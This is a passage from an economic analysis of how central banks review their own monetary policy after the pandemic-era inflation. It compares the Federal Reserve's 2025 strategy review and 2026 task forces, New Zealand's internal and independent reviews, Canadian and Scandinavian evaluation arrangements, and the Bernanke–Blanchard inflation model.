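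| Forecaster | Core inflation, year to fourth quarter of 2022 | Policy rate, end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FOMC median | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Blue Chip consensus | 2.6% | 0.5% (three-month Treasury bills) |
| Primary dealers' median | 2.5% | 0.75% |
| Outcome | about 5% | about 4.4% |

Core inflation leaves out food and energy, so an unforeseen war can explain only part of the miss. The FOMC's inflation forecast was slightly better than the other two.

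The interest-rate column is weaker support than it looks, because private forecasters were predicting what the Federal Reserve would do, not what it should do, and they had read its promises. Their inflation forecasts may have relied on the Federal Reserve's as well. Warsh calls this a "hall-of-mirrors problem" and cites work by Eric Engstrom suggesting that surveys and markets adjust too slowly away from officials' published projections. The private forecasters' agreement with the Federal Reserve is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent observers would be.

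A rough calculation gives some idea of how much each explanation could account for. John Taylor, a Stanford economist, proposed a rule for interest rates in 1993, and one version of it is:

interest rate = 0.5 + π + ½(π − 2) + (u* − u)

Here π, u and u* are inflation, unemployment and its sustainable rate, and 0.5 is the long-run real interest rate that FOMC projections implied at the time. In December 2021 the median official expected core inflation of 2.7% and unemployment of 3.5% at the end of 2022, and put u* at 4%. With those figures, the rule gives an interest rate of 4.05%. A committee that ignored employment above its maximum would drop the last term, which lowers the rate to 3.55%. The median official expected an interest rate of 0.9%. With actual inflation of about 5% and unemployment of 3.6%, the full rule gives 7.4%.

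The change from "deviations" to "shortfalls" accounted for about half a percentage point, and the forecast error for more than three. Another three points or so separated what the rule prescribed, given the committee's own mistaken forecast, from what the committee planned. Forecast errors do not explain that gap, but the promises might, and so might the belief that the shocks would fade by themselves.

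The same projections showed inflation back at 2.1% by 2024 with an interest rate of only 2.1%, but this is poor evidence that a rate of 4% was unnecessary, because the way participants make the projections pulls the later years towards 2%. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse*, found that the median two- and three-year projections are nearly always almost exactly 2%. Such projections show where officials wanted inflation to go more than where their policy would have taken it. Steil also argues that members who have published a forecast of their own rate decisions have a motive to vote in line with it even after newer data have discredited it.

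Both explanations are probably right in part, and they reinforce each other. The committee would have broken its promises if it had forecast 5% core inflation, just as it broke them in 2022, and without the promises it could have begun raising rates as a precaution in the autumn of 2021, even with the same bad forecast. The best evidence of how much the promises influenced the committee would be the transcripts of its 2021 meetings, which the Federal Reserve should publish in early 2027, after its usual delay of about five years. They will show how often members gave the strategy or the September 2020 promise as a reason to wait.

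### The review of 2025

In 2020 the Federal Reserve committed to reviewing its strategy about every five years. It announced the 2025 review in November 2024, set the scope itself and left out the 2% target. Leaving it out was defensible, since even economists who would prefer a higher target think that raising it while inflation is above 2% would look like giving up on bringing inflation down. Kohn still wanted the committee to explain why 2% was the right number, because many academics would choose a higher target and the general public a lower one.

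For the review, policymakers attended ten Fed Listens events around the country, where they heard from retirees, union members, small business owners, community colleges and others about how monetary policy affects them. In May 2025 academics presented research at a two-day conference in Washington. Staff also wrote ten papers for the committee, which discussed the review at five consecutive meetings from January to July. The papers covered the previous review and its foreign counterparts, the labour market, inflation, and how to make and explain policy under uncertainty.

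One of the papers examined the staff's own inflation forecasts since 2019, which had missed the size and persistence of the surge. It recommended watching the ratio of job vacancies to unemployed workers and using models in which inflation can accelerate sharply when the economy runs short of capacity. It also warned that what would have helped forecast inflation during the pandemic may be less useful in ordinary times.

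One paper found that average inflation targeting does better than ordinary inflation targeting when interest rates are stuck at their floor, but that the advantage largely disappears if a bank with an ordinary target uses well-designed forward guidance. The advantage shrinks further when high inflation is a bigger risk or when interest rates are normally further above the floor.

The FOMC unanimously approved a new statement, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee announces approval of updates to its Statement* (2025), and published it on 22 August 2025.

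| Subject | Statement of 2020 | Statement of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic conditions | Interest rates will hit their floor more often than in the past, so the risks to jobs and inflation are mainly downward | The strategy should work across a broad range of conditions |
| Inflation | Aim for an average of 2% over time, and for moderately more after a persistent shortfall | Aim for 2% over the longer run, with no making up for past shortfalls |
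| Inflation expectations | Keep them at 2% by means of the average | Act forcefully to keep them at 2% |
| Maximum employment | A "broad-based and inclusive goal" | The highest level that can last while prices are stable |
| Strong job markets | Respond to shortfalls of employment | Employment may exceed estimates of its maximum without necessarily threatening price stability |
| Conflicts between the goals | Weigh shortfalls of employment against deviations of inflation | Take a balanced approach to departures from both goals |

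The new wording on strong job markets is less of a reversal than the deletion of "shortfalls" suggests. Powell said the committee still held the view behind the word, that it should not raise rates merely because an uncertain estimate shows employment above its maximum. He added that tightening in advance would probably be warranted if a tight job market threatened price stability. The change thus allows the FOMC to tighten early again without committing it to do so.

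### What the Federal Reserve could find out about itself

A central bank has advantages in reviewing its own strategy, because its staff know the models and data and nobody has to persuade the committee to accept its own conclusions. The FOMC dropped the make-up strategy five years after adopting it, which is quick for a large institution. Fed staff also reported some unwelcome findings, which showed that the approach to employment risked rapid inflation under the conditions that followed.

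Nobody was assigned to decide whether the strategy had delayed the rate rises. Powell said that the emphasis on the floor "may have led to some confusion", and that people had not always interpreted "shortfalls" as the committee intended. Both remarks treat the problem as one of communication. Communication may have been the whole problem, but Powell is not well placed to judge that, because he led the earlier review and held the rate near zero under the resulting strategy. The Federal Reserve's *Q&As* on the review attribute the revisions to changes in the economy over the previous five years, which leaves open whether the old strategy had been a mistake or had become outdated.

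Leduc and colleagues acknowledge that the review also "did not delve deeply" into tools such as forward guidance and bond purchases, because expanding them had not been a recent concern. Yet if the strategy slowed the committee down, it did so mainly through the promises the committee made in September and December 2020. Brookings noted that the Federal Reserve had given no new explanation of when it would use these tools or what it had learned from using them in the pandemic.

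Brookings, by contrast, offers the best evidence that an institution can learn from outsiders without submitting to their judgement. Sack and English urged the FOMC to drop average targeting and the word "shortfalls", and it dropped both. Kohn asked it to define maximum employment as a level consistent with stable prices, and the 2025 statement does. Christina Romer complained in 2024 that the framework "almost didn't recognize" that inflation could become very high, and the 2025 statement covers a broad range of conditions. Brookings has some interest in this conclusion, because it hosted several of these discussions and Kohn works there. The FOMC might also have made the same changes without this advice, since the inflation surge had made the old wording look odd. But the changes match the advice closely enough that the FOMC probably did not ignore it.

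The Federal Reserve heard from critics at the Fed Listens events and the conference, but it did not face a forum in Bovens's sense. It hosted the events and chose the agenda, and the committee that had adopted the old strategy then decided what the evidence meant. Members of Congress can question the chair at two regular rounds of hearings a year. The review gave them a new strategy to ask about, but no independent finding on the old one.

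### Calls for outsiders, and the task forces of 2026

In September 2025 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called for an independent, nonpartisan review of the whole Federal Reserve, including its monetary policy, regulation, staffing and research. He argued that the bank had stretched its powers since the 2008 financial crisis, particularly through bond-buying, and so endangered its own independence. However, President Trump spent 2025 pressing the Federal Reserve for lower interest rates, so reviewers chosen by his administration would have been independent of the central bank but not of the administration, which was a party to the dispute.

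After his first meeting as chair, in June 2026, Warsh announced five task forces on communications, the balance sheet (the Federal Reserve's holdings of bonds and other assets), data, productivity and jobs, and inflation frameworks. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) named 15 external leaders for them and said that they would work independently, with support from its staff. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, is one of three leading the group on communications. Raghuram Rajan, who had told the House of Lords inquiry how economists come to share the same models, is helping to lead the one on the balance sheet. Greg Mankiw of Harvard, the Nobel laureate Thomas Sargent and William White, formerly of the Bank for International Settlements, lead the group on inflation. Warsh has also been an outside reviewer, having examined the openness of the Bank of England's policy committee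 in 2014 at that bank's request.

Reuters' *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review* (2026) contrasted this review with earlier ones, which relied more on internal analysis. But the outsiders only advise. "We're not outsourcing decisions to anybody," Warsh said in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), and he put the 2% target outside their scope until the committee had shown it could meet that target. The group on inflation is to revisit how the Federal Reserve understands and responds to what drives prices. That could bring it close to reviewing the decisions of 2021, but its published remit does not include judging whether those decisions were wrong.

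Christopher Waller, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, raised a sharper objection at a dinner the night before the announcement, telling Warsh that he could predict the groups' conclusions if he knew their members, according to Hindustan Times' *Kevin Warsh Wanted a 'Good Family Fight' at the Fed*. James Bullard, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, disagreed and thought that inviting credible outsiders was the way to build support for change. The list of names partly answers Waller's objection, because Sargent, Rajan and King are not people who repeat what a chair would like to hear. However, Warsh had publicly given his verdict on forward guidance before the communications group reported, and the FOMC had already dropped such guidance from its June statement. *Les cinq travaux de Warsh* (2026), from the French economic research institute OFCE, treats the initiative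 chiefly as a guide to the new chair's principles.

The groups will report first to the FOMC's 19 members, and Warsh will then present the findings to the public (Mena, 2026, *Takeaways from Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh's first congressional testimony*). Bernanke, by contrast, published his own report and took questions on it from members of Parliament. Warsh hoped most of the groups would finish by the end of 2026, but in mid-November the productivity group was still holding a conference to gather evidence.

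Others would rather have Congress demand better explanations than wait for reviewers. *Make the Fed's Report to Congress Worth Reading*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, proposes a law requiring the Federal Reserve to publish the interest rates that at least two standard rules prescribe and to justify any departure from them. In July 2026 the rules that the Federal Reserve tracks prescribed a rate slightly above its target range, and its report to Congress gave no specific reason for the difference. Later that month three committee members voted to raise the rate, and the committee raised it in September. Under such a law, the Federal Reserve would have had to explain in 2021 why its rate was several points below what the rules prescribed. Legislators could have questioned the decision while there was still time to change it, and later reviewers would have had a record of the reasoning.

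The 2025 strategy remained formally in force when Warsh took over, and he acknowledged in June that it still bound the committee. It calls for a balanced approach when the goals for employment and prices conflict. Harker (2026), in *The Fed Chair Picked a Side. The Committee Should Write It Down*, argues that the Federal Reserve has in effect given priority to stable prices and should say so in writing. Warsh denies that the two goals conflict over the medium term. Mint's *US Fed Chair Kevin Warsh to bring major change* reports that the FOMC will devote one of its eight meetings in 2027 to strategy, with no vote on rates, and that Warsh expects to do the same with two meetings in 2028.

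Some of Warsh's other changes could make a future review harder. He does not submit his own projections, and the communications group may propose changes to the minutes and transcripts. At his first meeting, the committee received one proposal instead of the usual several. Warsh thought this had deepened the discussion, and it may have. But a reviewer looking for a policy error has to compare the decision with the alternatives, and there are no written alternatives from that meeting.

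## Two reviews of the same decisions in New Zealand

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand reviewed its own monetary policy in 2022, and four years later two outside economists reviewed largely the same decisions for the finance minister. Their verdicts can be compared. The Federal Reserve also reviewed its own strategy, but nobody can tell what outsiders with the same access would have concluded. If a reviewer's independence matters as much as the argument for external review assumes, the two New Zealand verdicts should differ.

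### The Reserve Bank's review of itself

A 2018 law requires the Reserve Bank of New Zealand to publish an assessment of its monetary policy at least every five years, according to the bank's *Our response to the 2022 monetary policy review*. The first assessment appeared on 10 November 2022 and covered the years from 2017. During that period, a committee took over the decisions that the governor had previously made alone, and the government added a second objective, "supporting maximum sustainable employment", to that of stable prices.

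Staff at the Reserve Bank of New Zealand wrote the review, and the Bank recruited two outside readers: Warwick McKibbin, a professor at the Australian National University, and Lawrence Schembri, a former deputy governor of the Bank of Canada. Their brief, included in papers released by the New Zealand Treasury (2026), was to comment in writing on the final draft, much as a referee does for an academic journal. By then staff had chosen the questions and the evidence, so the readers could object to an argument but could not easily start a different inquiry. The Bank credited them with significant improvements to the draft, quoted Schembri's description of it as thorough and thoughtful, and published their reports with its own.

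The Bank's main conclusion was that cutting rates in 2020 had been "warranted" and had helped avoid the worst outcomes, but that tightening earlier in 2021 could have lessened inflation, according to interest.co.nz's *Reserve Bank five year review*. The review listed nine areas for improvement. The NZ Herald reported that the Bank wanted to understand better how supply shocks affect inflation, find new data sources and refine its measures of maximum sustainable employment. The Bank also concluded that the policy rate should remain its preferred tool, but that it should keep others ready, including negative interest rates. It should design any future scheme like Funding for Lending, which had supplied commercial banks with NZ$19 billion of cheap loans, so that it could end the scheme when conditions changed (RNZ (2022)).

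Staff also defended the committee's 2020 reasoning. The committee had eased policy knowing that it might regret doing so, because it feared a slump more than an overheated economy. Policymakers called this a "least regrets" approach, which means choosing the option whose worst mistake would do the least harm. The invented figures below measure harm to the public, and an option's regret is its harm minus that of the best option for the same outcome.

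| Date | Option | Economy slumps | Economy recovers | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Ease a lot | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Early 2020 | Ease a little | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| A year later | Keep the stimulus | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| A year later | Withdraw it | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In early 2020 the approach favours a large easing. A year later it favours withdrawing support, because in a stronger economy withdrawal would do less damage if growth faltered and continued support would add more to inflation. A reviewer can therefore approve of the 2020 decision and still ask why the committee did not apply the approach again as the facts changed. The Bank conceded little on this point, though it thought with hindsight that earlier or stronger tightening could have curbed inflation.

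In the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Monetary policy in review 2017 to 2022* (2022), Neil Quigley, then chair of the Bank's board, described the exercise as "publicly holding ourselves to account". That is impossible by Bovens's definition, under which accountability requires a forum separate from the actor. Parliament could have served as that forum after reading the review. But the government announced a second term for the governor, Adrian Orr, two days before the Bank published it, so public debate about the findings came too late to affect his reappointment, the most obvious decision they could have informed.

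### The review the finance minister commissioned

In July 2025 Nicola Willis, who had become finance minister in late 2023, wrote to Quigley and the governor, then Christian Hawkesby, that the 2022 review had used outside experts but was not independent of the Bank. Hawkesby replied that the Bank had made significant progress on the review's recommendations, and promised to cooperate. The Otago Daily Times' *Reserve Bank review was originally due to be finished by March* reports the exchange. Willis announced the independent review in February 2026. The reviewers were Athanasios Orphanides of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had sat on the ECB's Governing Council as Cyprus's central bank governor, and David Archer, a former assistant governor of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand.

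The review examined January 2020 to December 2022. Its terms of reference covered the committee's decisions and communication, the analysis behind them, the committee's additional tools, and how monetary policy fitted with government spending and taxes (National Party's *Independent review of Covid-19 monetary policy* (2026)).

Orphanides and Archer thought the committee's early response "praiseworthy" because fast rate cuts and bond purchases had supported the economy and kept the government bond market working. But they found that the committee then kept policy too loose. It took a full year to adjust after the stimulus had done its job, because it discounted better-than-expected data and played down the risk of high inflation. Inflation rose to 7.3% and unemployment fell to 3.2%, which they considered unsustainably low. The committee therefore had to raise rates further than it otherwise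 would have, which reduced growth and employment.

They also criticised the committee for rarely discussing the real interest rate, which kept falling even after the first rate rise in October 2021. In June 2021 the policy rate was 0.25% and annual inflation was 3.3%, so the real rate measured against past inflation was about −3%. By March 2022 the committee had raised the policy rate to 1%, but inflation had reached 6.9%, and the real rate had fallen to about −6%. The fall was smaller when measured against expected inflation, but policy still loosened despite the announced tightening, because the committee raised rates more slowly than expected inflation rose.

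The reviewers also faulted the Bank's preparation. They wrote that it was "inexplicably" not ready to set a negative interest rate in 2020, according to the Otago Daily Times, and that it later rushed some new tools into use. The Bank had known for years that its systems and those of the commercial banks needed work before they could handle a negative rate. Michael Reddell, a former Reserve Bank economist, considers the criticism about negative rates one of the review's strongest points. Being ready to set a negative rate might have spared New Zealand most of its bond purchases, which cost taxpayers about NZ$10.3 billion.

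The purchases lost money because the Bank had used newly created money to buy bonds with a low fixed return, and it paid its policy rate on that money. A bond yielding 1% makes money for the Bank while the policy rate is 0.25%, but loses it 4.5% a year once the rate reaches 5.5%. If the Bank sells the bond instead, it gets less than it paid.

The 12 recommendations fall into five groups.

| Subject | Recommendations |
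|---|---|
| Strategy | Adopt a clearer, more systematic way to decide under uncertainty; test more scenarios; check decisions against simple benchmarks |
| Evidence | Give more weight to real interest rates, near-term inflation and incoming data |
| Tools | Regularly review and test tools other than the policy rate |
| Committee | Encourage differing views; strengthen voting and transparency; give members enough research and analysis |
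| Law | Reconsider two sections of the Reserve Bank's governing act |

The advice on evidence has some support from Britain, where a formula using only past inflation forecast inflation two years ahead about as well as the Bank of England did. But near-term inflation also reacts to petrol prices. Reddell complained on Croaking Cassandra that the reviewers stressed the large fall in consumer prices in the June quarter of 2020 without mentioning its main cause, the collapse in oil prices, and that they never referred to core inflation. The problem had become real by the time they reported. In May 2026 the Reserve Bank provisionally expected fuel prices to push inflation to 4.2%. The OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, advised it to look through that rise as long as people's medium-term expectations stayed steady (The Business Times' *RBNZ's frequent remit adjustments risk policy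 error, OECD warns* (2026)). A committee that gave near-term inflation much more weight would be inclined to react to the rise instead.

The recommendation on the law is more contentious. One of the two sections lets the finance minister direct the Bank to maintain a minimum amount of capital and to have regard to the minister's views on financial risk. The other concerns the powers of the Bank's board. Orphanides and Archer thought the board should not be able to refuse to carry out the committee's monetary policy, because they worried that the Bank might hesitate to take large financial risks in a slump. But Reddell pointed out that the minister can already guarantee the Bank against losses, and did so in 2020. He argued that unelected officials who can lose billions of dollars should need an elected politician's consent. He has the better case on bond purchases, since a minister who has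 guaranteed the losses can be asked about them at an election. Willis has commissioned advice from the Treasury.

The report records one disagreement between its reviewers. According to a footnote, Archer "does not agree with this statement", and Reddell's account places the statement in the discussion of whether the committee encouraged diverse views. Archer has written on that subject for years. Members recorded no dissent during the pandemic, although the rules allowed votes. The reviewers could have asked members why. Both reviewers had the same access, but the report does not include the evidence that persuaded either of them. They agreed that the committee's arrangements should change to encourage more debate.

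### How far independence explains the difference

The two reviews agree on most of the facts. The comparison below also uses the Bank's own account of its 2022 findings on bond purchases, which its current governor, Anna Breman, repeated in the Otago Daily Times article *Govt to launch review of Reserve Bank's Covid response*.

| Subject | Reserve Bank, 2022 | Orphanides and Archer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
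| Easing in 2020 | Warranted | Praiseworthy |
| Tightening in 2021 | Could have curbed inflation by acting earlier or more strongly, in hindsight | A year late; the committee discounted good news about the economy |
| Bond purchases | Repaired the market and lowered long-term rates; keep as a tool | Helped at first; keep as a tool and ease the legal limits |
| Negative interest rates | Keep ready for the future | Should have been ready in 2020 |
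| Employment objective | Measure maximum employment better | The 2018 law played down price stability |

The important difference between the reviews is in the row on tightening. The Bank's phrase "in hindsight" implies that the committee made a forecast error but acted reasonably on what it knew. Orphanides and Archer thought the committee had the relevant data and gave them too little weight, which is a policy error. A minister who read only the Bank's review would have learned that the committee acted late, but not that it might have been at fault.

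Hindsight, as well as independence, could explain why the 2026 review was tougher. When the Bank reviewed its own decisions in November 2022, inflation was still above 7% and the policy rate had not reached its peak of 5.5%. Orphanides and Archer knew how much unemployment the later rate rises had caused. But in September 2025 the Bank's staff published a study of policy from 2021 to 2024, which RNZ (2025) summarised as concluding that the Bank could have moved more quickly or aggressively but had struggled against conflicting forces, including heavy government spending. Three more years of evidence had barely changed the Bank's verdict on itself, which makes it more likely that the 2026 review was tougher because of who wrote it rather than when.

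The comparison involves only two reviews, and a different pair of outsiders might have written something milder. Orphanides has argued for simple policy rules for much of his career, so one would expect him to recommend simple benchmarks. McKibbin and Schembri were also outsiders, but they were reading someone else's draft, which probably limited them more than any loyalty to the Bank.

The verdict of policy error also rests on less evidence than it could have. New Zealand's private forecasters held views much like the Bank's, but Orphanides and Archer largely set this aside because the Bank's forecasts influence other forecasts. Warsh makes the same argument about the Federal Reserve, and it has some force. Reddell replied that forecasters who think a central bank is badly wrong usually say so, but added that the committee, not the forecasters, is responsible for inflation.

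He also noticed that the reviewers hardly mention other central banks, though their terms of reference required them to consider comparable ones. A comparison could have favoured New Zealand's committee or counted against it. The committee was the first of the five to raise rates, and consumer price inflation peaked lowest in New Zealand. But Europe's gas crisis barely affected the country, and later estimates suggest that its economy had overheated more than almost any other advanced one. The reviewers had the expertise to weigh these facts, and doing so would have strengthened their case.

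Reddell thinks the outsiders were also too kind about 2020. They considered the early easing reasonable given the forecasts the committee was using. But the committee approves its own forecasts, and four of its members were senior economists inside the Bank, so judging its decisions by those forecasts excuses the people who produced them. Reddell thinks officials in New Zealand and elsewhere treated the pandemic mainly as a collapse in demand when it had also cut supply. He argues that a better understanding would have given them a strong case for not cutting the policy rate in March 2020, and probably for raising it very quickly, by the end of the first successful lockdown at the latest. He admits that the mistake was partly excusable and that he cannot explain why so many people made it.

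His alternative would have been hard for officials to follow in March 2020, when nobody knew how long lockdowns would last. But his objection to the method is sound. The committee's forecasts of the economy's recovery were wrong, so a reviewer has to ask whether it had good grounds for them. Orphanides and Archer asked that question about 2021 and faulted the committee, but they seem not to have asked it as rigorously about 2020.

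### What the reviewers could not do

Willis needed reviewers who understood monetary policy and whom the public would trust, and there are few such people. According to a note released by the New Zealand Treasury, its officials left Arthur Grimes off their original list because his public criticism of the pandemic response and of the employment objective might make him look biased. Grimes had chaired the Reserve Bank's board for ten years and been its chief economist. The officials' caution is understandable, but excluding people who criticised a decision in public leaves only those who approved of it, kept quiet, or lived elsewhere. The officials did not treat a career in central banking as a source of bias, although Archer had spent much of his at the Reserve Bank.

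Reddell, the review's sharpest critic, had known Archer for 20 years, had worked for him, and sat with him on the board of the Reserve Bank's staff pension scheme. He vouched for both reviewers' frankness. New Zealand's monetary economists are a small group, and the reviewers also had ties to the Bank.

The terms of reference also limited the length of the report. Reddell thought the minister had thereby more or less guaranteed superficial treatment of many issues. He compared the report with the Swedish economist Lars Svensson's 2001 review of New Zealand's monetary policy for an earlier government, which ran to almost 80 pages, and with a 62-page paper by Orphanides that was only background reading for Australia's review. The short report had little room for the losses or benefits of the bond purchases. The reviewers never stated how much the purchases had lost, nor did they assess the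 Bank's claim that the purchases had raised tax revenue by almost enough to cover the losses. The Bank's chief economist, Paul Conway, had repeated that claim in October 2025. The Bank had been concerned that reviewers would neglect such benefits, and Willis added them to the draft terms of reference at its suggestion.

Svensson had invited submissions from the public, but Orphanides and Archer did not. They interviewed a reasonable range of economists, and Reddell had a fairly long meeting with them and sent written material. But he found no sign that they had spoken to the ministers of the time, the parliamentary committee that questions the Bank, or the Bank's board. They apparently did not interview the Treasury secretary of the time either, who had attended the policy committee as a non-voting member and was one of the few people who had heard its discussions without having to defend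 a vote.

Some of these omissions followed from the terms of reference, which did not cover the people responsible for holding the committee to account, so the reviewers had little reason to interview them. Reddell had also told the reviewers, in material he posted on Croaking Cassandra (2026), that it was unfortunate that the terms left out the committee's written remit, to which the government had added house prices in 2021.

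James Ross of the Taxpayers' Union, which campaigns for lower government spending, called for a review with the full legal powers of a government inquiry, including the power to compel witnesses. Raf Manji, a former leader of the Opportunities Party, thought the finished review was thorough but noted that it had left out a method other countries had used to deliver stimulus without going through the banks (Manji, in *We shouldn't go into the next crisis without looking at an alternative*).

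### The charge of political timing

The government released the review on 22 September 2026, about six weeks before an election due in November. The opposition had objected as soon as Willis announced it. Chris Hipkins, the Labour leader, accused her of "cynical political manipulation" and said that if she had really wanted to know how the Reserve Bank had performed, she would have launched the review when she took office. Chlöe Swarbrick, co-leader of the Greens, made the same point about the delay. Labour had governed throughout the three years under review.

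Willis denied any political motive. She said New Zealanders deserved to know about mistakes that had harmed them, and asked whether she should hide the information because the last government had overseen the Bank at the time. She blamed the delay on the search for reviewers with the right standing who were free at the same time. The official papers support this explanation. Cabinet approved the review in August 2025, and she expected it to finish by March 2026, but Orphanides could not complete it before July.

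Those papers do not explain why Willis waited until 2025. The Reserve Bank sent the Treasury the 2022 readers' brief in December 2023, weeks after the government took office. The New Zealand Treasury's list of released documents includes a February 2024 report on an external review of the committee's performance. Officials did not propose terms of reference and reviewers until more than a year later. Willis attributed the delay to other work with the Bank, while Reddell attributed it partly to coalition partners. In opposition, Willis had criticised Labour for not explicitly including monetary policy in the national Covid inquiry, but her own government left it out of the inquiry's second phase, as Newstalk ZB pointed out. Even the original timetable would have put the findings in an election year.

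The review does not look designed to damage Labour. Its terms of reference left out the conduct of Grant Robertson, Labour's finance minister at the time, who would have been the obvious target. The reviewers praised the first year's decisions and blamed the later mistakes on the policy committee, which makes its own decisions. Reddell, who has criticised the Bank for years, thought the idea of a political plot was nonsense. He also noted that Robertson had appointed Orr on the recommendation of a board chosen entirely by the previous National government.

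However, one finding was politically useful to Willis, and it had the weakest support. The reviewers wrote that the 2018 law, by adding employment to the Bank's objectives, "effectively mandated" larger and longer departures from the inflation target. Willis quoted this in her response and reminded voters that her government had restored the single objective. But Reddell found no analysis in the report showing that the law had changed any decision, and Orr had repeatedly said that it had not. In November 2023 the Treasury passed on the same assessment from the Bank to Willis, with the explanation that the two objectives usually call for the same policy. When unemployment is unsustainably low and inflation is high, as in 2022, both call for higher rates. In 2020 and early 2021 the Bank forecast low inflation and high unemployment, so both called for lower rates. The Bank may have been defending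 its own record, but the reviewers had access to the committee's members and could have tested its claim.

A minister who commissions a review can benefit from it without influencing what the reviewers write, because she chooses the reviewers, the questions and the length, and speaks first when it comes out. The OECD had warned in May that the review might reopen the debate about how New Zealand runs monetary policy if people saw it as politicised, and it urged clear communication that the exercise was technical. That was difficult because the deputy prime minister, David Seymour, had already said that the Reserve Bank "lost its mind" during Covid.

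The Bank's response was polite but noncommittal. Its new chair, Rodger Finlay, welcomed the findings, and Breman, who became governor in December 2025, after the decisions under review, said officials would analyse them carefully and use them to improve the Bank's models and to advise the government on the committee's remit in 2028 (Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Reserve Bank welcomes findings of independent review of Covid-19 monetary policy* (2026)). Willis expects the Bank to report publicly on its response. The next formal assessment will be the 2027 statutory review, which the Bank will again write itself.

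### Outside panels and regular evaluations

Canada tried to combine the advantages of both approaches. In early 2024 the Bank of Canada began reviewing its exceptional pandemic policies of 2020 and 2021, chiefly its support for financial markets, its bond purchases and its promises to keep rates low. It also asked three outsiders to assess the review: Pablo Hernández de Cos, a former governor of the Bank of Spain, Kristin Forbes of MIT, and Trevor Tombe of the University of Calgary. In January 2025 the bank published the review, the assessment and a reply from its policymakers, the Governing Council (Bank of Canada (2025)).

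The panel had to judge whether the bank's report was "comprehensive, balanced and credible". It met the governor after the first draft of its assessment. Hernández de Cos, Forbes and Tombe (2025) began with the report's strengths, stressing how little time officials had to weigh their options, and then identified places where it needed more clarity or analysis. The Bank of Canada acknowledged that it should distinguish purchases meant to repair markets from those meant to stimulate the economy, and plan in advance how to end each programme. It also admitted that it was difficult to measure the effect of its bond purchases precisely.

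McKibbin and Schembri had done a similar job in New Zealand, but the Canadian panel had a clearer test to apply, and policymakers had to respond to it in writing. These improvements are easy to make, but the basic weakness remains because the bank still decided what to review. The Canadian review concentrated on emergency tools, and a panel asked whether a report is balanced is unlikely to reach its own verdict on when the bank should have started raising interest rates.

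Sweden has gone further by giving the job to its parliament. The Riksdag's finance committee assesses the Riksbank's monetary policy every year, and since 2006 it has also commissioned outside economists to evaluate longer periods, usually about five years. Charles Goodhart and Jean-Charles Rochet reported on 2005–2010, and Marvin Goodfriend and Mervyn King on the next five years. Karnit Flug and Patrick Honohan, former governors of the central banks of Israel and Ireland, covered 2015–2020. When inflation surged, the committee commissioned a report on 2022 alone, co-written by Anna Seim, instead of waiting for the next round.

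This arrangement addresses several of the problems in New Zealand. The body that commissions the evaluation also questions the governor, so the findings go straight to a forum in Bovens's sense. Members from several parties sit on it, which makes it harder for one minister to choose convenient timing or questions. Because the Riksdag evaluates good periods as well as bad ones, commissioning a report does not imply that anyone has failed. Breman, who was a deputy governor of the Riksbank before she moved to Wellington, has worked under both systems.

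It does not solve the shortage of suitable reviewers. King and Goodhart had both set interest rates in Britain, and Flug and Honohan had run central banks. Seim, an academic when she helped evaluate the Riksbank, became one of its deputy governors in 2024. There is no reason to think the prospect of a post affected her judgement, but in a small country the people qualified to evaluate a central bank are also those who might be invited to help run it.

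In Norway, the Centre for Monetary Economics at BI Norwegian Business School, rather than the central bank or parliament, appoints a small, changing panel of economists to write an annual report called Norges Bank Watch. The finance ministry helps fund it. The panel can criticise recent decisions while the officials who made them are still in office. It must also report on quiet years, when it may notice careless reasoning that has not yet done any harm. But it works mostly from what the central bank publishes and cannot require anyone to answer, so an annual evaluation is a poor substitute for a review with the access that Orphanides and Archer had.

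## How much of the inflation was due to policy

Orphanides and Archer concluded that New Zealand's policy committee tightened a year late. The harm done by that mistake depends on how much low interest rates in 2021 contributed to inflation, which reached 7.3% in 2022. Economists use models to estimate how much each cause contributed, and their estimates depend heavily on what a model explains and what it takes as given.

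A decomposition estimates how much each cause contributed to the inflation that occurred, while a counterfactual estimates what would have happened under a different policy decision. A decomposition can attribute little of the inflation to a central bank even when a counterfactual suggests that the bank could have prevented much of it, because a bank may be able to offset inflation that it did not cause.

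### The Bernanke–Blanchard model

The best-known decomposition, published in June 2023, is by Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. Blanchard had been one of the few economists who warned in 2021 that American government spending might overheat the economy. The model in Bernanke and Blanchard (2023), in *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, has four equations, here partly in words:

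wage growth = πᵉ + α × (last quarter's inflation surprise) + β × (tightness − α × last quarter's tightness)

inflation = wage growth + price shock

πᵉ = δ × long-run expectation + (1 − δ) × last quarter's inflation

long-run expectation = γ × its previous value + (1 − γ) × last quarter's inflation

Wages rise with the inflation people expect in the short run, πᵉ, and with the tightness of the labour market, meaning how hard employers find it to hire. The α term is the "catch-up" effect, in which workers try to win back the buying power they lost when prices rose faster than they expected. Prices follow wages, except when a price shock, such as more expensive oil or a shortage of car parts, raises them. When δ and γ are close to 1, people's expectations are well anchored, meaning they barely move after a burst of inflation.

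The table shows inflation, in percentage points above normal, after two kinds of shock. The figures come from the equations, using Bernanke and Blanchard's two sets of illustrative values. Feedback is weak when α = 0.2, δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.95, and strong when α = 0.6, δ = 0.7 and γ = 0.9. The starting size of the labour-market effect, 0.2 points, is invented.

| Shock | Feedback | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
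|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off price rise | Weak | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| One-off price rise | Strong | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Lasting tight labour market | Weak | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

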